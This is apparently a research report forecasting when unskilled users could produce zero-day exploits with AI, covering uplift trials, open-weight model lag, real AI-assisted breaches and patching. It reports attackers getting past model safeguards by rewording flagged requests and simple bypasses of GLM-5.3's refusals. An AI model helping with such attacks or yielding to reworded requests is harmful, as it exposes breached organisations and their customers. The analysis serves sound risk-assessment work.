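No published trial appears to have asked novices to produce a zero-day exploit. The closest studies compare people with and without AI on test systems. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the main trial of lower-skilled users, which AISI commissioned from RAND. Yu and colleagues ran a smaller one alongside their survey. The training company Hack The Box compared teams in a three-day hacking contest, and IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported the results.

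| Study | Participants | Task | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people, novices and technical users | Three attack chains on test systems | Half had no AI, at random | Mostly no statistically significant uplift |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 people, in 20 pairs matched by experience | Eight hours attacking a test network | One of each pair, at random, had no AI | Mean score of 65.95 with AI and 26.75 without |
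| Hack The Box, reported by IT Brief | 1,078 teams | 36 challenges | 958 teams did not use AI agents | Large gains for experienced teams, weaker results for less-skilled ones |

The trial by Aguirre and colleagues is the only one of these designed to measure how much AI helps novices. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and used models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest chain of attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

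The 18-point gain was not statistically significant, which means that chance could plausibly explain it. If half of the 157 participants were novices, about 39 novices would have had AI and 39 would not. With groups that small, chance can easily produce a gap of up to about 20 points. The result is compatible with no uplift or with twice the measured uplift.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the model taught or encouraged people enough to get started but helped less with the attack itself. Novices who completed a challenge finished 2.2 times faster with AI, although this too could have been chance. Models refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, so the trial measured the models with their safeguards on.

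These participants used chatbots and had to do much of the work themselves. RAND later concluded that people without security expertise could now solve all the challenges, based on runs by its own researchers. They used Claude Code with two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their requests and intervened only to get past processes that had stopped responding.

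The conclusion is plausible, but RAND did not test it on new participants. Its researchers would have recognised a stalled process more readily than a novice would. One model also took advantage of progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which may have made at least one attempt easier than it should have been. More importantly, finding a hidden piece of text proves success in these challenges, so it is always clear whether an attempt has succeeded. With an unknown flaw in real software, the user may have only the agent's claim of success to go on, and in Forescout's OpenNDS test most models' claims were very unreliable.

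Yu and colleagues' trial is a better guide to what a person adds to an agent. Participants with AI used Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the researchers also ran the same agent alone for the same length of time. It scored 76, more than the average participant who used it, but never got past the outermost part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI did, as did three of the 20 without. A user who left the agent running would have collected many findings but missed the deeper ones. However, the researchers ran the agent alone only once, and seven of the people with AI got no further than it did.

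Participants intervened 1,131 times, about seven times an hour each. In 48% of cases they told the agent what to do next, and in 17% they approved something it proposed, which they could do without expertise. They pointed out an error only 40 times. Even when they gave directions, the agent mostly kept doing what it was already doing. This suggests that a few well-chosen instructions mattered much more than constant supervision, although a novice might not know which instructions to give. Someone working without AI got the highest score, 158.

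Hack The Box's contest appears to contradict the finding that novices gain more than technical users, but neither result is strong. The difference in Aguirre and colleagues' trial could be due to chance, and Hack The Box did not assign AI to teams at random, so the less-skilled teams that used agents may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. Both results could also be true if a chatbot helps beginners most by explaining the basics, while an agent, which can work quickly in the wrong direction, is more useful to someone who can redirect it.

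Smaller studies don't settle how much skill a user still needs. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) had no control group and followed only one person, a computer science student who was new to hacking contests. The student had about six years of technical work experience, which most beginners lack.

### How long the skill delay lasts

At Level 2, S lasted at most nine months if it began with Heelan's exploits in January 2026 and ended with Otto's in October. The limit is 16 months if we count from June 2025, when XBOW's agents were already demonstrating attacks on unknown flaws in web software, which is closer to what Otto did. The true figure could be lower in either case because another beginner may have succeeded earlier without telling anyone. Both figures also include the wait for access, since Otto used free models.

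At Level 3, no outsider without expertise is publicly known to have gotten a working exploit, five months after Searchlight Cyber used a public model to get one for WordPress core. Six months to a year from July 2026 would put the first case between January and July 2027, unless safeguards delay it longer. That range seems reasonable for targets like WordPress core, because the experts contributed little there and anyone can install a test copy to see whether the attack works.

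Novices are likely to take longer to produce browser exploits with AI, because XBOW's Chrome exploit still depended on its researchers' judgement and no study has shown that a novice can supply that judgement.

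## Which models a low-skill user can reach

A, the last term in the estimate, is the further delay until low-skill users can reach a model as good as the one the experts used. In the illustrative estimate, A is 12 to 18 months. The actual delay depends on how companies release their strongest models and how soon somebody publishes an equally good model that anyone can download.

### How a model reaches the public

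Most people use a model through its maker's website or app. The model runs on the company's computers, so the company can monitor requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. It can also train the model to refuse some requests. A hobbyist can sign up in minutes but may find that the model won't help with the essential steps of building an exploit.

A company worried about misuse can limit a model to organisations it has vetted, and it often places fewer restrictions on their security work. A hobbyist with no employer in the field is unlikely to qualify.

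The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run, change and share the model. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or recall the model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still works to some extent, but people with the weights can often undo that training.

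A low-skill user needs only one suitable model, so the wait for access is A = min(P, O), where P is the wait for a public model that is still useful for the task despite its safeguards, and O is the wait for an open-weight model of the same ability. Better safeguards lengthen P without affecting O.

### Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's cyber models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave about 150 vetted organisations access to it through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme was meant to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

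A public version with cyber safeguards, Claude Fable 5, followed in June. Later that month, a US export-control directive led to its suspension. The public could use Fable 5.1 by 1 September (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*), so the interruption lasted less than three months. By 3 December, Fable 5.2 was the highest-scoring closed model available to the public.

The suspension shows how much control a company and its government keep over a closed model after release. But the public still had a strong model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which Searchlight Cyber used in July to build its WordPress exploit.

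OpenAI similarly offers GPT-5.6 Sol to the public with safeguards and lets vetted users apply for its specialised cyber models. Established security firms used the public model to make both the WordPress and Chrome exploits, so a low-skill user may not need the specialised models. But the firms' success doesn't show whether the safeguards would block the same requests from an unknown user.

A company that intends to publish a model's weights may first limit access to vetted users. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that the Chinese company Z.ai was giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. By 17 September, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, was describing GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

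### How far behind open-weight models are

Jaeho Lee and Barry published an estimate of O in October 2026 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, they used an index that combines several cybersecurity test results into one score, and looked for closed models that scored about the same as the best open-weight model.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3. Among closed models, GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had scored 162 and 165 in April. GLM-5.3 was therefore about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Closed models had since reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

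Lee and Barry counted back from October, when GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for at least a month. Measured from the release, the delay was probably closer to five or six months.

AISI had published a similar estimate in July, using its own tests. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It gave less weight to the network result because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

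Raschka's estimate of the gap is much shorter. He looked for the day when a public closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The closed model Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier, or about three months. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days.

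| Estimate | Ability measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Most of the difference seems to come from what the tests measure. Epoch's general index, which works much like its cyber index, showed an average delay of four months in the first part of 2026. An open-weight model can be close to the best closed models at most tasks and still be poor at hacking.

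For example, Raschka found that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind on general ability at launch. The British and American governments also tested its cyber capabilities (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

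Developers can also widen the gap on purpose. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The estimates also cover different models, since Epoch published its cyber estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released. In December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, so the cyber delay to the release of Kimi's weights was four to five months, about twice the 64 days that Raschka found for the same model's general ability.

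Raschka counted only closed models that the public could use, while the cyber estimates include restricted ones. Including restricted models could make the cyber delay look longer, but leaving out Mythos Preview would not change Lee and Barry's figure, because GPT-5.5 passed GLM-5.3's score in the same month.

The choice of test could matter even more. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. Developers may train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles public tests. Public tests could therefore understate the lag on tasks with no published answer, such as finding an unknown flaw.

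### When an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a useful starting point because experts got the earliest known Level 3 exploits from it. Adding Lee and Barry's six to seven months to 7 April gives a date between early October and early November 2026. AISI's wider range gives early August to early November.

We can check these dates against two open-weight releases. GLM-5.3's weights were public by mid-September, just over five months after the Mythos announcement. The model scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index, but Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reported that it came close at writing exploits, the skill that matters most here. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights followed on 4 November, almost seven months after the announcement. If Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview, AISI's comparison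 suggests that an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by then.

Other tests of GLM-5.3 gave mixed results. Z.ai reported that it beat two much newer models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding known flaws. But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed only three of the security firm Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better.

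Even if Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, it could be worse at writing exploits, particularly if Moonshot's removal of hacking data worked. No published test appears to show an open-weight model fully matching Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The best estimate for when one will is October or November 2026, but any time from September 2026 to early 2027 is plausible.

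Halstead and Righetti reasoned that Elite Exploit Uplift had not happened, since the public had no access to Mythos without strong safeguards. The new open-weight releases weaken that argument, but nobody appears to have tested how many professionals could write an elite exploit with one of these models.

### Running an open-weight model

A low-skill user may be able to download a model but not run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a "3T-class" model, which has roughly three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, the parameters would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, nearly a hundred times as much as a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Most hobbyists would have to rent computers or pay a company to run the model for them. Such a company can add its own checks, but the developer can't require every company to do so.

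A hobbyist could afford to use these models. In AISI's tests, each attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. With $1,000, someone could make about 11 attempts with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or more than 800 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro was noticeably weaker, and more attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

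Models that fit on a home computer take longer to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models' performance within a year. If that also holds for hacking, people could run a model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview on their own computers by about April 2027, without needing a company's permission.

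### What safeguards and head starts achieve

The GovAI survey asked respondents how release policies would affect the risk from worms once AI could provide Elite Exploit Uplift. In the default scenario, the developer published the weights with no safeguards. Halstead and Righetti compared this with two alternatives. In one, the developer kept the weights private and used refusals and other safeguards. In the other, vetted defenders got an unrestricted model four months before the developer published the weights.

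The median expert and the median superforecaster expected both alternatives to reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Respondents thought safeguards mainly hinder lower-skilled attackers. If so, safeguards have a limited effect on worms built by states and criminal groups, but matter more for a forecast about low-skill users.

However, safeguards on one model cannot stop someone who has another model that is just as good. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but did not work against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But others have had similar results with earlier open-weight models. AISI met only occasional refusals, and the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was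 given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Schneier argued in a July post on his blog, Schneier on Security, that companies' safeguards would fail in the long term because smaller, cheaper open models, especially several working together, were "just as good as the frontier models". He also saw no way to make a model that could repair software but not attack it, since both depend on the same knowledge.

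In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reached a similar conclusion about restricting Mythos. Both writers were somewhat early, because that summer CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Schneier's point about knowledge has held up better, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations even though Moonshot had tried to make Kimi worse at hacking.

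A delay could help even if safeguards don't last. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best models before attackers have equally good ones without safeguards. In the about five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That gap was slightly longer than the head start in the GovAI survey. Each flaw defenders fix in that time leaves one fewer for a hobbyist to find later, although some survey respondents thought publishing the weights would undo much of the benefit.

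Others think the delay mattered less. In the autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little sign of disaster. After a wave of serious flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but admitted to being nervous.

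A month with little damage is weak evidence either way. Attackers may need longer than that to make use of a new model, and the damage may have been small because defenders had used Mythos first. Lambert was also discussing harm, so his evidence would not include a hobbyist who used GLM-5.3 to get an exploit but never attacked anyone, even though that would settle this forecast.

A has clearly shrunk. At Level 2 it is zero, because Otto used free models. At Level 3 it was five to seven months, counting from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards stop every low-skill user, AISI's range, counted from the WordPress exploit in July, suggests that an equally capable open-weight model will arrive between November 2026 and February 2027.

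A is four to seven months and S is still six months to a year, so lack of skill is now more likely than lack of access to hold a hobbyist back. In the mid-2025 estimate, lack of access was the more likely obstacle.

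## What attackers and defenders have done with these models

By late 2026 a hobbyist could download models about as good as the ones experts had used to produce Level 3 exploits. If hobbyists were getting zero-day exploits from them, some of those exploits would probably turn up in real attacks. Investigators have documented several cases in which AI carried out much of the attack, but none clearly involved both a zero-day and an unskilled attacker. The only public example of an unskilled user producing a zero-day exploit with AI is a reporter's exploit for a WordPress plugin, which was a test on his own computer.

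### A zero-day in criminal hands

In May 2026, Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), prominent cybercriminals were planning together to attack many systems with a script. The script bypassed two-factor authentication, a second identity check after the password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. Google did not name the tool but told its maker about the flaw.

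The exploit bypassed only one of two barriers, so an attacker still needed a valid username and password. A developer had created the flaw by writing an exception into the login code, assuming that something could always be trusted. Like the mistake on the library's website, the flaw caused no crash, so fuzzers and conventional code scanners would probably have missed it. Google thinks the strongest models are good at finding such flaws because they can infer what the developer intended and detect where the code contradicts it.

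Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped the criminals both find the flaw and write the exploit. The evidence it published is mostly about the script's style. The script had long, tutorial-style comments, detailed help menus, a textbook layout and a severity score that Google thinks a model made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write much the same script.

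It is also unclear whether the attack would have succeeded. Google wrote that it may have prevented the attack by discovering the plan. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably hindered it.

These criminals were not low-skill users. GovAI places well-known criminal groups at OC3, two levels above hobbyists, although "prominent" describes their track record rather than their ability to write exploits, and some successful criminals rely on stolen passwords and have never written one. The case therefore shows that AI helped experienced attackers get a zero-day exploit, roughly as the NCSC had forecast for skilled attackers a year earlier. The exploit was Level 2 or Level 3, depending on how well defended the unnamed tool was.

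John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) that for every zero-day Google could trace to AI, there were "probably many more". This is plausible, because Google recognised this script by features that would be missing if someone had rewritten it. But Hultquist did not estimate how many, and the untraced cases could also all be the work of skilled attackers.

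Some attackers have added AI to existing operations. Google observed APT45, a North Korean military group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Other attackers experimented with giving a model more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases so that it would examine code more like an expert.

### Amateurs and known flaws

The best-documented unskilled attacker used AI to break into 14 companies. He was attacking other organisations from a server he had taken over. The server's owner copied the attacker's working files before cleaning the machine and gave them to a friend at OALABS, a security research group. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that he used Claude Code for most of the work and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for a little of it.

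The files let researchers see what the attacker typed, which is rare. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that he left the agents to explore the targets, write exploits and collect the data. He was also careless about his own security. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he asked Claude to help edit a CV containing his full name and education history.

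The safeguards barely slowed him. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude flagged a policy violation nine times and Codex once, and he could usually continue after rewording his request. Researchers and criminals often make the same requests, so a model that refused him more often would also have refused legitimate researchers more often.

However, the exploits OALABS describes him developing were for n-days, so the agents did not have to find an unknown flaw. The case is still strong evidence that a person with little skill can direct an agent through a real attack. Agents now do some of the work that used to stop amateurs from using an exploit they already had.

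The attacks on South Korean banks that came to light on 30 September 2026 exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. Shinhan Bank counted about 25,000 affected customers, while KB Kookmin Bank counted 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*.

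Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a free harness that scans for vulnerabilities and works out how to exploit them. The security firm CrowdStrike then found records of the suspected attacker's sessions with an AI coding tool. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the sessions used three models, including the open-weight GLM-5.3.

CrowdStrike concluded from personal details in the sessions that the suspect may be a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province. Some news reports make this sound more certain than it is. Reuters' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reports that the firm had "moderate confidence" only that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who probably wanted money. The South Korean police had not ruled out an organised group.

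South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said it was now possible to hack with AI "even without specialized skills". The bank attacks may not be an example of this. One of the sessions included a request to create a security researcher's CV, and if the suspect had that background, he was not a low-skill user. There is also no public sign that the attacks used a zero-day. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) blamed outdated defences, which an attacker could probably have got through without a zero-day.

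Google's next major case, in November, involved a system built to exploit n-days, which are vulnerabilities that already have a patch. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, describes the system, called exploit_agent, which Google found on an exposed server. It examined software updates to identify the weaknesses they fixed, wrote exploits for them and tried those exploits on computers that had not yet installed the update. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, stressed that it did this without human involvement.

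The server also held data stolen from victims, so at least some of its operator's attacks had worked. Google did not say how many organisations the system had breached or how skilled the operator was. Leaving the server exposed was a beginner's mistake, but building such a system would take more expertise than most beginners have. The operator could have obtained the system from someone else or had an AI model write it.

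| Case | Flaw | Attacker | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor bypass (May 2026) | Zero-day | Prominent criminals | Wrote the exploit, probably helped find the flaw |
| 14 companies (June 2026) | N-days, where OALABS describes the exploits | One low-skill person | Explored targets, wrote exploits, collected data |
| South Korean banks (September–October 2026) | No zero-day publicly identified | Unknown, possibly one 26-year-old | Scanned for flaws and planned attacks |
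| exploit_agent (November 2026) | N-days | Unknown | Studied patches, wrote exploits, attacked |

Investigators learned about three of these four attackers from files the attackers had left exposed. More careful attackers, who are probably more skilled on average, would be missing from the table, so it is a poor guide to how attackers in general use AI. Careless beginners should be more likely to appear in it, which makes the absence of a beginner with a zero-day mildly informative.

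### Counts of exploited zero-days

Google also counts the zero-days that attackers are known to have used. It found 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that Google's monthly average rose from eight in 2025 to 11 in the first eight months of 2026. That implies about 88 zero-days in those eight months, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

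August had 22 zero-days. The other seven months of 2026 averaged about 9.4, not far above the previous year's average. A month with 22 would be very unusual if zero-days turned up independently at that rate, but they tend to come in groups because one attack may chain several flaws. A single month is too little to establish a new trend.

N-days increased faster than zero-days. Total exploited vulnerabilities, including zero-days, rose from 10.5 a month to about 18, so n-days rose from roughly 2.5 to seven. On these rounded figures, n-days account for about 60% of the increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes Google's researchers as saying that attackers may find it easier or more efficient to have AI analyse patches than to look for new zero-days.

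None of this reveals much about low-skill users. Google can count a zero-day only if someone uses it in an attack and someone else notices. The WordPress core exploit of July 2026 would not have counted when Searchlight Cyber built it, because the firm reported the flaw instead of attacking anyone. The figures would also omit a hobbyist who only tested an exploit at home, and might omit an attack on a plugin with a few hundred users.

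The totals also combine attackers of every kind. If 100 hobbyists got zero-day exploits in one year, five used them and investigators noticed all five, the annual total would rise by five. That would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, since the total fell by 22 between 2023 and 2024. But a large rise could come entirely from states and criminal groups that had started using AI.

A more useful count would record who wrote each exploit and whether AI helped, but investigators often cannot tell. Markovic (2026) writes in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that vulnerability records have no standard label for flaws found with AI, even when defenders found them. Companies that run software on their own servers often fix AI-discovered flaws without publishing a record.

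### Easier targets

The security firm TrustedSec and the security specialist Adrian Sanabria argue against worrying about amateurs with zero-days, because amateurs can attack easier targets without them. Many organisations use weak passwords, leave systems exposed to the internet or fail to install patches. Someone who can get in that way has little reason to spend days looking for an unknown flaw.

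The attacks of 2026 mostly support this. The man who breached 14 companies relied on known flaws, and so did exploit_agent. In November, Hultquist told reporters that attackers in general were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

Known flaws are also plentiful. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Markovic reports that attackers were seen using only 0.23% of those disclosed during the year. Many of the rest are useless to an attacker because they do little harm or affect software that hardly anyone runs. But even if only one in 20 were useful, attackers would have had more than 500 new ones to use from August alone.

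Models also make known flaws easier to exploit, as Mythos Preview's Windows exploits showed. An amateur with such a model could attack anyone who waited a week to install an update, which for many purposes would be nearly as useful as having a zero-day.

This is a good reason to expect amateurs to do considerable harm before they use many zero-days, and to expect few zero-days among their attacks. It is a much weaker reason to think they could not get one. Amateurs who could get a zero-day may still choose easier methods, so counting zero-day attacks would underestimate how many people could get one. A single hobbyist who produced a working exploit out of curiosity would be enough to settle the forecast.

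The objection does have a smaller effect on that date. If few amateurs want zero-days, fewer will try to get them, and the first success may come later. Criminals who sell tools to amateurs would also have less reason to build one that finds unknown flaws. But people other than criminals might try too. The reporter wanted a story, and students and hobbyists have long looked for flaws out of curiosity or for rewards.

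An amateur who wants to break into a particular organisation may need a zero-day if it installs every patch promptly. If AI helps more organisations patch promptly, amateurs will have fewer known flaws to use and more reason to look for unknown ones.

### Whether software stays as easy to exploit

The mid-2025 estimate also assumed that software would not become much safer. Defenders' use of the same models in 2026 is a first test of that assumption.

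Firefox is the most encouraging example. Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in it, and Mozilla fixed them, so anyone who searched the fixed version with a similar model would find far fewer. An open-weight model came close to matching Mythos Preview in the autumn, months after Mozilla could start acting on those findings.

But Opus 4.6 had searched Firefox a few weeks earlier, and the newer model still found about 12 times as many vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 searched for only two weeks, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, if one model finds no vulnerabilities, that is only weak evidence about what the next will find. Mozilla will have to repeat the search with each new generation of models, preferably before attackers can use them.

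Mythos Preview found much less in curl, a data-transfer program that many other products include. Its search produced one confirmed flaw. Curl's code is far smaller than a browser's, and its developers have been fixing reported bugs for decades. It may have few serious flaws left, or it may have flaws that Mythos Preview could not recognise, and an attacker limited to a similar model would be unable to tell which.

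Repairs like these delay an attacker more when the attack needs several flaws. Suppose defenders have fixed a proportion p of the flaws that a model can find, and an attacker with a similar model independently finds k usable ones. The chance that at least one still works is 1 − p^k. If the attack chains three different flaws and the attacker has k candidates for each, the chance that the whole chain can still work is (1 − p^k)^3.

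| Share already fixed | One flaw needed, 10 candidates | Three flaws needed, 10 candidates for each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 28% |
| 99% | 10% | Less than 0.1% |

If defenders fixed 90% of flaws, an attacker who needs only one would still usually succeed. Fixing 99% would lower every attacker's chances and leave an attack that needs three flaws with almost no chance. The number of candidate flaws also matters, as XBOW's spare flaws for Chrome showed. The formula overestimates the chances of attackers who have the same model as the defenders, because both would tend to find the same obvious flaws, but it underestimates the chances of attackers with a newer model.

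Fixing flaws should therefore delay browser exploits more than exploits for WordPress and its plugins, which may need only one or two flaws. Browser makers also have security teams that can keep up with hundreds of reports, while a free plugin's developer may have no one to help. The incomplete fix for WPIDE, the plugin in which the reporter found his flaw, shows that a small developer can miss part of a problem.

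Serious flaws also remain in popular software. Searchlight Cyber used a public model to find a way into WordPress core three months after selected defenders began using Mythos Preview. In October 2026, PHP's developers issued emergency patches for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. PHP is decades old and runs on a large share of the world's websites, so many people had already had time and reason to look for such flaws.

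As far as anyone knows, researchers found the PHP flaws before criminals did. In October, PHP, a publicly important program, still contained at least two flaws that a person with the right model could find. A hobbyist using a similar model in September might have found one of them, though the researchers' skill may have contributed a lot to the discovery.

### From a patch to a protected computer

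A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. An organisation first has to know which of its machines run the affected software. It may then test the update in case it breaks something, and wait until it can restart the machines. If the flaw is in a component such as curl, the maker of each product that includes curl may need to issue its own update. Some old devices no longer receive updates.

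WannaCry was released 59 days after Microsoft's patch for EternalBlue, but attackers now need much less time. In February 2026, an AI agent made by Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week. A defender's use of AI had indirectly led to attacks on customers who were slow to patch.

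Defenders had even less time with PHP, because details leaked before everyone could install the patches. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. According to SC Media UK, five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The emergency response may have prevented it, or attackers may not have had enough time.

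How soon a low-skill user could get a zero-day exploit depends on how quickly defenders find flaws. Slow installation of patches affects that forecast less, because an uninstalled patch leaves people exposed only to n-days, but it increases the number of people an amateur could attack. Defenders' speed at finding flaws has improved much more than everyone else's speed at installing the fixes, which is another reason to expect more n-day attacks in the near term.

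In the longer term, defenders may gain the advantage, as Halstead and Righetti also suggest. Suppose that each year programmers add 1,000 flaws to a body of software, and defenders find and fix 10% of the existing flaws. The number of flaws will settle at 10,000, where additions and repairs are equal. If AI raises the repair rate to 50%, the number will settle at 2,000.

At that rate, the gap between the number of flaws and its new level would halve about every 17 months. After a year and a half, nearly 6,000 would remain, and attackers would have better tools for finding them than before. The number would also fall less if people used AI to write more software with less checking. With 3,000 new flaws a year instead of 1,000, the total would settle at 6,000.

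These numbers are only illustrative, but Google expects a similar pattern. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) predicted that developers would eventually use such models while writing software, making code "more difficult to exploit than ever". Until then, he expected "a critical window of risk" while defenders fix the flaws in existing software and attackers look for them too.

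A low-skill user's first Level 3 exploit would probably come within that window. Repairs have made some programs harder to exploit, especially Firefox, and someone who needed a Firefox exploit might have to wait considerably longer. But a user who would accept an exploit for any widely used program needs only one whose developer is still behind on repairs.

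## Which evidence should change the estimate, and by how much

By December 2026 a beginner had exploited an unknown flaw in a WordPress plugin, but nobody had confirmed a beginner doing the same to hardened software. People who accept both facts can still disagree about how soon a beginner will exploit an unknown flaw in hardened software. New evidence will not settle the disagreement unless they agree beforehand on which evidence should change their estimates.

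### A question that could be settled

Forecasters handle this by writing a question with rules for answering it. For Level 3, the question could be whether, by 31 December 2027, a person with no training in programming or security will have used publicly available AI to produce a working exploit for an unknown flaw in widely used, hardened software. That deadline falls between two estimates. The evidence from 2026 suggests a first case between January and July 2027 for targets like WordPress core, while the superforecasters in the GovAI survey gave 2029 or 2030 for the event they were asked about.

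Each row of the table gives a rule and the effect of changing it while keeping the others.

| Condition | Rule | Effect of a different rule |
|---|---|---|
| User | No job or course in programming or security, and fails a short test without AI | Allow experts: yes, since July 2026 |
| Software | Current version with default settings, in use on at least 10 million systems | Allow any plugin: probably yes, since October 2026 |
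| Help | Any public model and published harness, but no advice from a security specialist | Let a specialist build the harness: earlier |
| Flaw | Unknown to the maker on the day the exploit first works | Count any flaw that users cannot yet patch: earlier |
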